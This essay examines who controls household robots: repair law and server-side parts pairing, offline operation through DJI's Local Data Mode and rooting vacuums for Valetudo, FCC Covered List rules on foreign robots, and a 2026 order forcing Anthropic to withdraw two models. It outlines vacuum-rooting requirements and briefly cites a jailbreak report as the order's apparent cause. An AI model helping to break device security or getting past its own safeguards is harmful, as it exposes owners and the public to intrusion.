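Suppose a family in Oregon owns a humanoid whose VLA runs on the vendor's servers. In 2028 the left arm fails. The vendor sells the family a new one and supplies the manual and the calibration program, as the law requires. The arm passes its self-test, and the robot's onboard computer accepts it. But when someone asks the robot to put a cup in the sink, the server checks the robot's parts against its records, finds that the new arm's serial number isn't listed, and sends no movement commands.

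The repair exemption to Section 1201 doesn't help, because it only lets the family break a lock on their own device, and the server belongs to the vendor. Breaking into the server could be a crime under computer-misuse law. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported a decision that involved a related problem. Much of what hindered the researchers came from the companies that hosted the models, which could close a user's account whatever the office decided about locks.

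US warranty law doesn't cover the refusal either. It generally stops a vendor from making a warranty conditional on the customer using the vendor's own parts or repair service. The family could keep the warranty on the rest of the robot and still have no working VLA.

Oregon's limit on parts pairing is the family's best argument. The law defines parts pairing as using software to identify parts by a unique identifier, and that definition doesn't depend on where the software runs. If the server rejects a working arm because of its serial number, the vendor appears to be doing what the law forbids. No court has ruled on this, and the vendor could argue that the law regulates the product and not the online service behind it. The family would also need the attorney general to take up the case.

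The argument is much weaker if the server rejects the arm for a technical reason. An arm from another company might be 200 grams heavier or bend differently, and a VLA trained only on the original could drop the cup. No repair law requires a vendor to retrain its model for someone else's arm. To find out whether the reason is technical, the attorney general could ask what happens when the vendor's own technician fits an identical arm. If the server accepts that one after a database change, the model could already control the arm.

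In Texas, the family would have to show that the database change is a repair tool that the vendor gives to its authorised repairers. In Europe, the repair directive wouldn't apply. But if the seller had fitted the arm as a remedy under the legal guarantee, the robot and any online service included in the sale would have to work afterwards. A family that fitted the arm itself after the guarantee expired would have no such claim.

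The Deere order has the wording that would help most. It covers repair functions, "whether onboard or remote," that a machine needs to work fully to factory specifications. Under a rule like that, registering the new arm on the server would count as part of the repair, and the vendor would have to let the family do it. But the order applies only to Deere's farm equipment.

The order also shows a risk for robots that depend on more than one company. Some Deere machines have engines from another manufacturer, called Company A in the order. Deere needs Company A's approval to share some of the tools for those engines. The order requires Deere to use its best efforts to get that approval, but it can't compel Company A to agree. A robot vendor that rents its planning model from Google could be in the same position, willing to accept the new arm but unable to make the model work with it.

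A state could fairly easily add the words "onboard or remote" to its repair law. The vendor would then have to treat a robot with a properly fitted replacement arm as it would after an authorised repair, but it could still shut down the server for everyone.

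## Running a robot without the vendor's servers

A robot that never contacts its vendor can't lose functions because the vendor's server closes or rejects a new arm. To run a robot this way, an owner can use an offline mode if the vendor provides one, replace the server with software written by volunteers, or choose a robot whose designs and software are public. Each option gives the owner more control than the one before but also takes more work.

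### DJI's Local Data Mode

On October 29, 2026, DJI (2026) released Local Data Mode for the ROMO 2, the successor to the vacuum that Azdoufal wanted to drive with a PlayStation controller. The mode disconnects the vacuum's app from the internet and keeps maps and camera images on the owner's devices. The vacuum can still navigate, avoid obstacles, follow customised cleaning instructions and return to its dock.

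Keller (2026) reported in *DJI Romo 2* that an owner can use all of the vacuum's functions without DJI's servers by controlling it from her phone over Bluetooth. Bluetooth has a short range, so an owner at the office presumably can't start the vacuum or look through its camera. techAU also expected owners to lose remote access, and noted that DJI hasn't published a full list of affected features. DJI also hasn't explained how running the vacuum without its servers affects Matter, a standard that lets one smart-home system control devices from several companies.

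The ROMO 2 still needs the internet once, during setup. The owner has to create an account, and the vacuum goes online to make its first map. DJI stores that map locally after she turns the mode on, but its announcement doesn't mention deleting any copy already on its servers. If DJI closes those servers years later, someone who buys a used ROMO 2 might be unable to set it up.

Dyson lets owners avoid this problem by setting up its robot vacuum offline with a file on a USB stick, according to Dyson's *Software Download*, although the company recommends its app for the full range of features. DJI's claim that Local Data Mode is an industry first is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

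The mode wasn't ready when the ROMO 2 went on sale in September. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* listed it as "coming soon", and owners later got it through a free firmware update. As with Bambu Lab's Developer Mode, a later update could remove it. Keeping the vacuum offline prevents that but also blocks security fixes. DJI has promised the mode only for the ROMO 2 and future models, so owners of the first ROMO, whose homes Azdoufal could see into, may never get it.

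Local Data Mode would have protected them from strangers seeing their video, because the video would never have reached the server. An owner can test the mode by turning it on, blocking the vacuum at her router and starting a clean. For most households, a mode like this is the best way to go offline, because an owner can turn it on in a minute and turn it off again if she misses the remote features. But she can't use it to change how the vacuum behaves, and she has it only because DJI decided to offer it.

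### The iLife vacuum that stopped

If a vendor doesn't offer an offline mode, an owner can try blocking the vendor's servers. Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, noticed that his $300 iLife A11 vacuum was constantly sending logs and other telemetry to its manufacturer. He blocked the servers that received this data but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a while and then wouldn't turn on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*.

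A service centre got the vacuum running several times, but each time it failed again after a few days at home. After the warranty ran out, Narayanan took it apart. He found a debugging connection that gave him full access without a password. The logs contained a command with the same timestamp as the failure, and when he reversed that command, the vacuum worked again. He also found a program called rtty that allows full remote control, according to Polskie Radio's *Chinese robot vacuum bricked after blocking data*.

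Narayanan told the story in a blog post, *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me*, which corbet (2025) shared on social media that October. Narayanan accused the manufacturer of disabling the vacuum because he had blocked its data collection.

His evidence supports only part of that accusation. The command seems to have stopped the vacuum, since reversing it solved the problem, and someone outside the house could have sent it through rtty. But finding rtty on the vacuum doesn't prove that anyone used it, nor does a matching timestamp prove that iLife sent the command.

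The motive is even harder to establish. The vacuum failed only at home, where Narayanan was blocking the telemetry, but the service centre had also reset its firmware before each successful test. The vacuum's own software might have shut it down after failing to deliver its logs for several days. Narayanan acknowledged that the cause could have been "automated enforcement" rather than deliberate punishment. Tom's Hardware reported that the manufacturer, iLife, had decided to disable the vacuum, but did not include a reply from the company.

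He could have tested his explanation by unblocking the telemetry at home for a month, then blocking it again and recording all the vacuum's traffic until it failed. Even if the shutdown was automatic, iLife should have told buyers that the vacuum wouldn't work without telemetry.

Narayanan eventually got the vacuum running entirely offline, but he did it with custom hardware and his own Python scripts, which few owners could manage. Anyone who plans to block a robot's connection should try it for a couple of weeks while she can still return the robot.

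### Replacing the cloud with Valetudo

A vacuum is less likely to stop working if another program answers its messages in place of the vendor's server. Valetudo, a free program that the German programmer Sören Beye started in 2018, does this on the vacuum itself, so the owner doesn't need a separate server.

Valetudo leaves the vendor's firmware in place, and that firmware still steers the vacuum. CNX Software's *Valetudo is a cloud-free web interface for robot vacuum cleaners* quoted the developers' description of it as a "mock cloud". When the owner wants the kitchen cleaned:

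1. She opens a web page that the vacuum provides over the home Wi-Fi and selects the kitchen.
2. Valetudo turns her choice into the kind of message that the vendor's server would have sent.
3. The firmware carries out the command and sends its map and position to Valetudo as if to the vendor.
4. Valetudo shows her the map in her browser.

None of this requires the internet. According to Valetudo's *Frequently asked questions*, camera-based obstacle avoidance also keeps working because the supported vacuums already run it on their own processors.

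Valetudo's *Supported Robots* lists just under 50 models. The list is short because the security researcher Dennis Giese first has to find a way to root each vacuum, meaning to gain full control of its computer. That can require several previously unknown security flaws. Once he publishes a method, the vendor usually fixes the flaws, which makes newer models harder to root. Beye also has to work out, without documentation, how the firmware and the vendor's server communicate.

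Small differences between vacuums can determine whether they can be rooted. Dreame sold two identical-looking versions of its L20 Ultra, and only the one whose serial number starts with R2394 can be rooted. Roborock changed the memory chip in its Q7 Max around the middle of 2024, and the method doesn't work on vacuums with the new chip. A buyer can identify the new chip only by taking the vacuum apart, and then she can't return it. Narayanan's A11 isn't on the list, although several supported vacuums from other brands use the same hardware design, the CRL-200S.

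How hard Valetudo is to install depends on the vacuum. Some Eureka models need only a Linux laptop and a USB cable, while many Roborocks must be taken apart completely. For a typical Dreame, the owner needs a small adapter board, a serial adapter, some cables and a USB stick, according to Valetudo's *Dreame rooting and installation*. Basic knowledge of Linux helps. Some Dreames use secure boot, and changing their files without first defeating it would make the vacuum permanently unusable. The installation script handles this step.

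Beye warns that installing Valetudo can't be undone and that the vendor's app stops working. He doesn't try to reproduce every feature of that app, and Valetudo doesn't support multiple maps, which is inconvenient in a house with two floors. He advises owners who are unsure about installing it not to.

The vacuum also stops receiving automatic updates. To update the firmware, the owner has to type commands to install a complete new copy, a process Beye calls potentially dangerous. He wrote in Valetudo's *Firmware Updates* (2026) that new firmware had only ever improved the supported vacuums. Owners who refuse updates for fear of losing a feature have so far mostly missed improvements.

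A repair can make a rooted robot depend on the vendor's cloud again. Dreame's L10 and Z10 models tend to fail when components come loose from the circuit board, and the replacement boards can't be rooted, according to Valetudo's *Buying Supported Robots*.

Valetudo is largely the hobby of one person, Beye, but its users depend on him less than they would on a vendor. If he stopped working on it, the installed copies would keep running. He has ruled out handing the project to a successor, but its licence would let someone else continue the work under another name.

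Roborock owners can use Luke Lashley's Roborock Local Server, a less drastic option. The forum post *Roborock Cloud-Free Control (No Hardware Mods Required)* says it needs no disassembly and is fully reversible, though the poster hadn't tried it. The owner needs her own web domain, security certificates and a computer to run the server. python-roborock's setup instructions also include importing her rooms and cleaning routines from Roborock's cloud. As Moxie's owners learned with OpenMoxie, it's best to import data while the vendor's servers are still running.

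### Robots with public designs

The owner of an open robot can change its software without first finding a security flaw. She can read the program that moves an arm, lower the arm's maximum speed or replace the model that controls it. If the mechanical designs are public too, she can print a replacement for a broken part or pay a local workshop to make one.

Several such robots cost much less than NEO. The table gives their prices or estimated parts costs from 2025.

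| Robot | Price | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | About $230 in parts for two arms | One arm picks up and sorts small objects after a person demonstrates with the other |
| XLeRobot | From about $660 in parts | Two small arms on a wheeled cart do light chores, often with a person steering |
| Reachy Mini | $299, or $449 with a computer and battery inside | A desktop robot that talks and moves its head but has no arms |
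| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | Less than $5,000 in parts | A 3D-printed humanoid about 80 centimetres tall that can walk |
| K-Bot | $8,999 | A larger humanoid for software developers |

The SO-101 works with LeRobot, free software from the AI company Hugging Face. The owner moves one arm by hand while the other copies it, and LeRobot records the joint positions and camera images. She repeats a task perhaps 50 times and trains a model on the recordings. The second arm can then attempt the task alone.

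In 2025, Hugging Face's researchers tested their small SmolVLA model on the arm's predecessor. It succeeded in about 78% of attempts at picking and placing, stacking and sorting blocks. That is a good result for a model that can run on an ordinary computer, but moving blocks on a table is much easier than cleaning a kitchen, and the arm can't lift a full saucepan.

Reachy Mini, a robot from Hugging Face and the French company Pollen Robotics, has open software, but its owner can still install an app that sends every question to a cloud-hosted language model. An open robot can therefore fail the router test too, although its owner can replace the app with one that runs on her own computer.

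The maker of an open robot can also go out of business. K-Scale Labs, the California company behind K-Bot, closed in November 2025 and cancelled its outstanding orders. Its designs and software remained public, so developers could continue the work without the kind of rescue that Moxie needed. But a customer who had ordered a finished humanoid would have to build one from those designs, which meant finding suitable motors, assembling them and getting the robot to walk safely.

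Open robots are therefore a good choice for people who want to learn or experiment, but no one yet sells an open humanoid that an ordinary family could rely on for housework.

### The costs of going offline

An offline robot is much harder to attack from a distance, so missing a security patch is less serious than on a connected one. But someone nearby may still get in through Bluetooth, as the Unitree flaw showed, and malware on a family laptop could reach the robot over the home network. Valetudo doesn't encrypt the connection between the vacuum and the owner's browser. Beye argues that it doesn't really need to, and that standard web encryption suits public websites better than devices at home. An unencrypted connection is acceptable on a well-protected home network, but making the vacuum's control page reachable from the internet would be reckless.

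An owner who wants to control the robot from work can set up a virtual private network, or VPN, an encrypted tunnel between her phone and her home network. Unlike the buyers of Unitree's Go1, she holds the key to the tunnel and knows that it exists. She has to keep the VPN software up to date, which the vendor would otherwise do. Beye lists security updates and remote access among the responsibilities that owners take on when they run Valetudo on their vacuums.

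Some robots lose more ability than others without the vendor's servers. A vacuum that already navigates with its own processor loses little, while a humanoid might become noticeably worse at difficult chores, as Google's tests of its first on-device model suggest.

The owner may also have to pay for repairs that the vendor would otherwise have covered. Many vacuums can be rooted without breaking a warranty seal, but the vendor could still refuse a claim if the new software caused the fault. Valetudo comes with no warranty. Beye advises people not to buy a robot if they wouldn't be comfortable buying a replacement. That is sensible advice for a vacuum, but it would stop almost everyone from experimenting on a $20,000 humanoid.

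The most serious drawback is that the owner may be responsible for injuries. Suppose she raises the speed limit on her robot's arm, and it breaks a visitor's wrist. The visitor could claim that she was negligent, and the vendor could argue that its original limit would have prevented the accident. The vendor might still be liable if a faulty motor had caused the injury. In Europe, the visitor would find it hard to claim against the volunteers who wrote the software, because the European Union's new liability directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

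An owner can reduce these risks by keeping the robot's original speed and force limits, testing new software when nobody else is in the room, and recording her changes. She should also ask whether her home insurance covers a modified robot. The worst likely accident with a vacuum is a scratched table or someone tripping, but with a humanoid it is serious enough that she should get the insurer's answer in writing.

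### Who can do this, and who could be paid to

Anyone who can use a phone can turn on Local Data Mode. Valetudo has only a few thousand users by Beye's estimate, while vendors sell roughly 20 million robot vacuums a year. The work of installing Valetudo must discourage many owners who would like to stop using the cloud. The difference doesn't measure how many such owners there are, because many others probably don't mind the cloud.

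Independent firms could do that work for them. Suppose a technician charges $80 an hour and takes two hours to install local software, set up a VPN and show a family how to use both. The $160 bill would be more than half the price of Narayanan's vacuum but less than 1% of the price of a NEO. The firm could spread the cost of adapters and training over hundreds of customers and offer its own warranty.

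For vacuums, a better business might be to buy supported models second-hand, install the software, test them and sell them ready to use. Customers wouldn't have to worry about ruining a new machine or finding that it has the wrong memory chip. The firm could also sell spare parts. Beye reports that good replacement batteries for Dreame vacuums are hard to find, and suggests a holder that would let owners insert standard battery cells.

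A firm offering this service would face several obstacles. Valetudo's licence permits commercial use, but Beye has asked people not to sell it, so a considerate firm would get his agreement or write its own program. US law may forbid the firm from selling a service that breaks digital locks, and European law may make it liable as a manufacturer if it substantially changes robots before selling them. Insurance against that liability might cost more than the technician's time.

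An owner would also have to trust the firm. If it keeps a password to every customer's VPN, a thief who steals the list could reach all their homes, much as one credential exposed the Go1s. The firm should hand over all the passwords when it finishes and connect again only when the customer asks. She could then hire another firm if she were unhappy, which she can't do when only the vendor can change her robot.

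Paid local service could soon help many owners of open robots, and of robots whose vendors provide an official way to control them locally. It would do much less for owners of locked robots, because even a skilled technician can't install a program on one if nobody has found a flaw in it. Beye doesn't think owners should have to depend on such flaws, since a flaw that lets an owner take over one vacuum may also let a criminal control thousands. He wants laws that require vendors to let buyers use their devices without the cloud, or with their own server, from the day of purchase.

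That would be a much better basis for independent service than continually finding new security flaws. Vendors could still offer their cloud as an option and fix every flaw they found. A family that wanted to leave the cloud could then pay someone nearby to set up the alternative, without needing a robot with the right serial number or risking ruining it.

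## Import bans and permission to update

Since July 28, 2026, the US government has kept most new foreign-made robot designs off the market, which leaves fewer choices for a family that wants a robot it can run offline. The decision would also have stopped security fixes for many robots already in American homes, but the government issued a waiver the same day.

### How a radio regulator came to restrict robots

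Almost every electronic device gives off radio waves, so a vendor generally needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it can import or sell a new design in the United States. The FCC also keeps the Covered List of equipment that national security authorities consider an unacceptable risk, and nothing on that list can get a new authorisation.

The list originally named particular companies, such as the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei. In December 2025 the FCC began adding whole categories of foreign-made products, first drones and then home routers. On July 27, 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination about robots. The next day the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*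 that the FCC didn't assess the risks itself and had no legal power to refuse, which would make the listing hard to challenge in court.

A vendor can still sell a new foreign design if the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) grants it a Conditional Approval. Companies have until January 1, 2028 to apply.

According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, people who already own a foreign robot can keep using it, and shops can keep importing and selling any design that the FCC authorised before the listing. But the FCC can revoke authorisations, and the Federal Register lists streamlined revocation among the FCC's proposed rule changes. Revocation would presumably stop further sales without affecting robots already in people's homes.

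### What counts as a foreign robot

The definition has four parts, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*. It covers a mobile machine that:

- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground
- operates at a distance from a person, by following commands or responding to its sensors
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any dock
- contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation

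The software can run on the robot or on a server, and it includes the weights of AI models.

The definition covers many robots besides humanoids. A three-pound vacuum with a two-pound dock is heavy enough, and ordinary home Wi-Fi is far faster than 200 kilobits a second. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn mowers are covered if they meet the definition, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). A small desktop robot like Vector would probably be too light. The definition also excludes cars, drones, medical devices such as powered wheelchairs, and fixed industrial arms.

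A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it passes a test from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. The vendor must manufacture it in the United States, and US-made components must account for more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

If the parts for a humanoid cost $10,000, the foreign ones must cost less than $3,500 in total. A vendor that imported an onboard computer for $3,499, the price of a Thor developer kit, would have less than a dollar left for other foreign parts. A robot assembled in California can therefore count as foreign. New Roombas probably would too, since iRobot's Chinese owner, Picea, makes them in Asia. A Chinese company that built its robots in Ohio from mostly American parts could sell them, because the test doesn't depend on who owns the factory or where the engineers designed the robot.

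The listing covers finished robots but not their parts. In *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the law firm Sidley noted that a motor or battery sold on its own isn't covered. An owner can therefore still order a replacement motor from China.

### The rule that nearly stopped security fixes

The FCC authorises a particular design, but its rules normally let the vendor make some changes, called permissive changes, without applying again. A Class I change does not worsen the characteristics that the vendor reported to the FCC, and usually needs no paperwork. Many software updates fall into this class. A Class II change worsens those characteristics but keeps them within the legal limits, for example by increasing radio interference. The vendor has to send test results to the FCC and wait for its acceptance before selling the changed product.

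In October 2025 the FCC made equipment on the Covered List ineligible for this procedure, effective that December. When the FCC added robots to the list in July, the rule also applied to designs it had authorised years earlier. A family could have kept its robot vacuum, but the vendor could not legally have fixed a flaw that let strangers look through the camera.

The FCC prevented this with a waiver, the *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026). Until at least January 1, 2029, it lets foreign robots authorised before July 28 receive software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include all updates that ensure the robot's "continued functionality", such as security patches and changes that keep it compatible with different operating systems.

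A robot may well outlast the FCC waiver that lets its vendor update it. Suppose a Chinese company sells the same vacuum in Paris and Chicago in January 2028. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require the company to fix security flaws in the Paris vacuum until January 2033, but its permission to fix the Chicago one is guaranteed for less than a year. The FCC probably won't let that permission lapse. Its draft of *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* proposed making the waivers permanent, along with permission for limited hardware changes. But the FCC hadn't adopted the proposal by November 2026, so a family buying a foreign robot now can't be sure that the vendor will be allowed to maintain it.

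### Would a new skill qualify?

The waiver clearly covers a security patch, but it is less clear whether it covers an update that lets a robot do a new chore, such as new weights from a foreign vendor that let its humanoid empty a dishwasher. The FCC's notice doesn't mention such a case, and no court has decided one.

The wording seems to count against the vendor. A robot that couldn't empty a dishwasher before doesn't need the new weights to continue functioning, and a family that has to keep emptying the dishwasher suffers little harm. The law firm Cooley (2026) described the waiver as covering "basic" updates.

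The vendor could answer that the notice gives examples of permitted updates and isn't explicitly a complete list. It might also argue that a dishwasher skill needs no permission because the FCC's authorisation concerns radio emissions, which the skill doesn't affect. But security patches don't usually affect radio emissions either, and the FCC thought they needed a waiver.

| Change to a foreign robot authorised before July 28, 2026 | Does the waiver allow it? |
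|---|---|
| A patch for a security flaw | Yes |
| A fix that keeps the robot working with a new phone operating system | Yes |
| New weights that make a humanoid less likely to fall on someone | Very probably |
| New weights that add a chore | Unclear |
| A restriction that the vendor presents as a security measure | Probably |
| A redesigned motor or a different Wi-Fi chip | No |
| New weights on the vendor's server, with nothing installed on the robot | The vendor may not need the waiver |

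A restrictive update like Bambu Lab's might therefore be permitted more easily than one that owners would welcome. Bambu Lab said it was protecting customers from hackers, which sounds more like mitigating harm than adding a dishwasher skill does.

One set of new weights can both fix a flaw and add a skill, and the FCC would find the two as hard to separate as European regulators would. Class I changes usually need no filing, so the vendor would generally decide whether an update counts as Class I, and the FCC might never examine it. A cautious vendor might still hold back new skills in the United States while releasing them elsewhere.

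The last row of the table gives vendors a reason to keep models on servers, where they can replace a model without changing the authorised robot. The FCC might object, because the definition of a covered robot includes software that runs remotely. But the restriction on updates applies to changes to equipment, and it would be hard to show that a robot had changed if every file on it was the same. The rule is meant to protect Americans from remote control by foreign companies, but it could make Americans' robots more dependent on those companies' servers.

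The waiver deals with changes made by the company that holds the authorisation. It doesn't mention software that an owner installs herself, such as Valetudo. The FCC is unlikely to pursue her unless the software makes her vacuum interfere with other people's radios.

### Permission to change hardware

The waiver doesn't cover hardware. According to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), new units of an authorised robot have to be identical to the design the FCC approved, apart from permitted updates. If a supplier stops making a Wi-Fi chip, the vendor needs a separate waiver or a Conditional Approval to use a different one. Without either, it may have to stop making the robot.

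On October 22, 2026, the FCC granted the first hardware waiver for robots, which lets Intel modify automated guided vehicles in its factories for one year. Earlier hardware waivers were for routers and mostly helped companies keep producing them, while this one covers machines already in use. Legal 500 noted that even the nature of the changes is confidential, so other companies can't tell what the FCC might allow them to do.

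Intel needed the government's consent to change these vehicles, even though it uses them in its own factories. Unlike Intel, a family with a broken humanoid has no lawyers to ask for a waiver, though it shouldn't need one to fit an identical replacement part. The harder case would be a vendor that wants to send every owner a redesigned elbow because the original keeps failing.

### Who has received an exemption

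The first Conditional Approval for robots, on September 9, went to four lawn mower platforms made by the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to an FCC (2026) notice. ANSCER, an Indian company that makes robots for moving goods around warehouses, received one on September 18.

More followed in October. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) listed five:

- a robotic floor cleaner from Matic, a Californian company
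- guided vehicles and mobile robots from Volley Automation, in Colorado
- the Sourccey mobile robot from Vulcan Robotics, in New York
- the Violet robot from Haystack Robotics, in Oregon
- guided vehicles from T-Robotics, in South Korea

Further robot exemptions came in November, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *FCC Clears More Drones, Inverters, Robots From Covered List*.

To apply, a company has to list its robot's parts and the country each came from. It must also name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company, identify who is responsible for software updates, and explain why it doesn't already make the robot in the United States. It must also submit a plan for moving production there, with dates, planned hiring, investment and the extra factory space in square feet. Someone at the company must report on its progress every quarter. Squire Patton Boggs observed that the process is not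 much like a product certification.

The robot approvals have no end date, unlike router approvals, which expire after about 18 months. A robot approval lasts as long as the company follows its production plan and the robot passes updated vetting, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*.

This condition creates a risk that owners can't see when they buy the robot. Suppose a company gets an exemption in 2026, sells a new mower to thousands of families and then cancels its American factory. If the Department of War withdrew the exemption, the mower would become covered equipment, and the vendor would need a waiver to update it. The July waiver applies only to robots authorised before July 28, 2026, so read literally, it wouldn't cover this mower. The FCC would probably issue another one, as it has for each category so far.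 But the families' security fixes would depend on that new waiver, even though cancelling the factory wouldn't make their mowers any less safe.

In November the FCC reported that approvals took 24 days on average, down from 40, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). Across drones, routers, inverters and robots, 71 companies had received approvals and had promised a total of $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs. That averages about $62 million and 66 jobs per company, though the promises probably vary a lot between a large router company and a small robotics start-up.

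### Security or protectionism

The government gives two reasons for the listing. The first is that foreign-made robots could let someone spy on Americans or take control of the machines, and the determination cites the flaws in DJI's vacuums and Unitree's robots as evidence. The second is that the country could come to depend on foreign suppliers for machines that matter to its economy and defence.

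Both concerns are reasonable. A government can't inspect every update to every robot, so it has to consider who might put pressure on the vendor. The determination cites a Chinese law that requires companies to report software flaws to the government within two days, so Chinese officials could learn how to get into a robot before its owner receives the fix. A separate determination on power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, describes a foreign manufacturer that, after a commercial dispute with a distributor, remotely disabled inverters it had already sold. A robot vendor could disable a family's humanoid in the same way.

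In *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defended the listing as mainly a security measure, arguing that the government had acted before foreign robots became as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment had. It also welcomed the effect on industry, arguing that American companies could now compete in a protected market. The argument for acting early is a good one, since keeping a risky product out is much cheaper than replacing it in millions of homes.

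China's government has long accused the United States of using national security as an excuse to shut out Chinese companies. The design of the robot listing partly supports that accusation. A vendor can avoid the listing by buying more American parts, even if its software is insecure. A foreign vendor with excellent security still needs an exemption, and to get one it has to promise to build in the United States. On October 28, President Trump issued a proclamation calling for trade negotiations over robots and raising the possibility of tariffs, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026). This also suggests that the administration wants to promote American manufacturing as well as prevent spying.

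The rule's treatment of existing robots fits poorly with its security aims. Suppose a Chinese company makes a vacuum that sends video through the company's servers, then designs one that keeps all video in the house. If the FCC authorised the first vacuum in 2025, the company can keep selling it in the United States, but it can't sell the safer one without an exemption.

The listing applies to every foreign country, although Squire Patton Boggs found that the evidence was largely specific to China. So far the Department of War seems to have used exemptions to bring the listing closer to that evidence. None of the seven companies named above is based in China. It would have been more honest to name the countries of concern in the rule, and a Swedish mower company would not have had to promise an American factory.

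American robot companies obviously stand to gain from the rule. The FCC published a collection of supportive statements, including one in which Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics praised the agency's "bold leadership action". The FCC chose which statements to include, so they don't show what the industry as a whole thinks. Households have more to lose, at least at first. Consumer Reports noted that the dominant vacuum companies, such as Roborock, Ecovacs and Dreame, are Chinese and that most of the supply chain is overseas. If few of these companies get exemptions, Americans will have a smaller choice of new vacuums and will probably pay more.

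### Does it help to run the model on the robot?

An onboard model reduces some of the risks that worry the government. A robot that can interpret a room without a server has less need to send video abroad, and a foreign company can't stop it by closing a data centre. But the flaws cited in the determination had little to do with where the AI ran. Unitree's hidden tunnel and Bluetooth flaw would also have worked on a robot with an onboard model.

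Running its model onboard doesn't take a robot off the list either. The definition includes software wherever it runs, and a robot meets the connectivity condition if it has a part that *can* connect to a network, even if the connection is switched off. A foreign vacuum that kept every map and image on the device but connected to the owner's phone over Bluetooth would still be covered. Matic advertises that its floor cleaner processes its camera images on the robot, but the company still needed an exemption.

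A foreign vendor could avoid the listing by leaving out the network hardware. Owners would control the robot by voice or buttons and install updates from a memory stick. This would remove most of the risk of remote spying, but not the dependence on foreign suppliers. The robot would also have the usual drawbacks of staying offline.

Conversely, a robot built in Ohio from mostly American parts would stay off the FCC's Covered List even if its vendor ran the planning model on a server in China, because coverage depends on where the hardware comes from. The FCC has proposed restrictions on equipment that contains software from companies named on the list, but a Chinese AI company that isn't named could keep supplying the model. For a family worried about who can see into its kitchen, the server's location matters much more than where the robot's motors were made.

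## Government orders that reach the model

The Covered List affects which robots Americans can buy. A government can also affect robots that people already own by ordering a company to stop serving the model behind them. In June 2026 the US government forced an AI company to withdraw two models within hours. They were general models, not robot models, but the same order could stop a robot that relied on one of them.

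### Ninety minutes to comply

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and barred it from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). 9to5Mac reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

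The US government's order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out. But Anthropic argued that the order was so broad that the company had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans.

The department used an "is informed" requirement, according to Harvard Law Review. Officials tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the company then breaks the law if it exports without one. Officials don't have to publish anything. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules.

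Two weeks later, a second letter exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. The department then lifted the controls on June 30, MeriTalk reported, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1 with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American institutions.

Nearly a week after the order, the government still hadn't given an official reason, and members of Congress from both parties wrote to demand one, according to Duncan (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

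If a public model can help people break into computers, a government may have to act within hours, because a long notice period would give attackers time to use it. That urgency doesn't justify leaving customers without an explanation afterwards. Transformer also criticised the government for acting without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger, so other companies couldn't tell what would get their models withdrawn.

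The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). In August the government reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it, so a robot vendor choosing a planning model can't read the terms on which the government might restrict that model. The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only.

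### What the same order would do to a robot

Suppose a humanoid robot in Ohio runs its VLA on board but uses a general model on another company's server to plan its chores. The Commerce Department then sends that company a letter like the one Anthropic received.

1. The company has to work out which requests come from foreign nationals. The robot's requests identify the vendor's account, not the person speaking. Checking the owner's passport wouldn't help much, because the robot also takes instructions from a cousin visiting from Canada.
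2. The company blocks every request to be safe.
3. The robot finishes picking up a cup, asks the server for its next step and gets an error message.
4. The vendor switches the robot to another model, if it has one ready. Otherwise the robot can follow only short commands until the vendor has tested a replacement, since a planner that words its steps differently might confuse the VLA.

The government has never contacted the vendor or the owner, and it may not know the robot exists. If the vendor also relied on the remote model to detect people nearby, the robot should not move at all.

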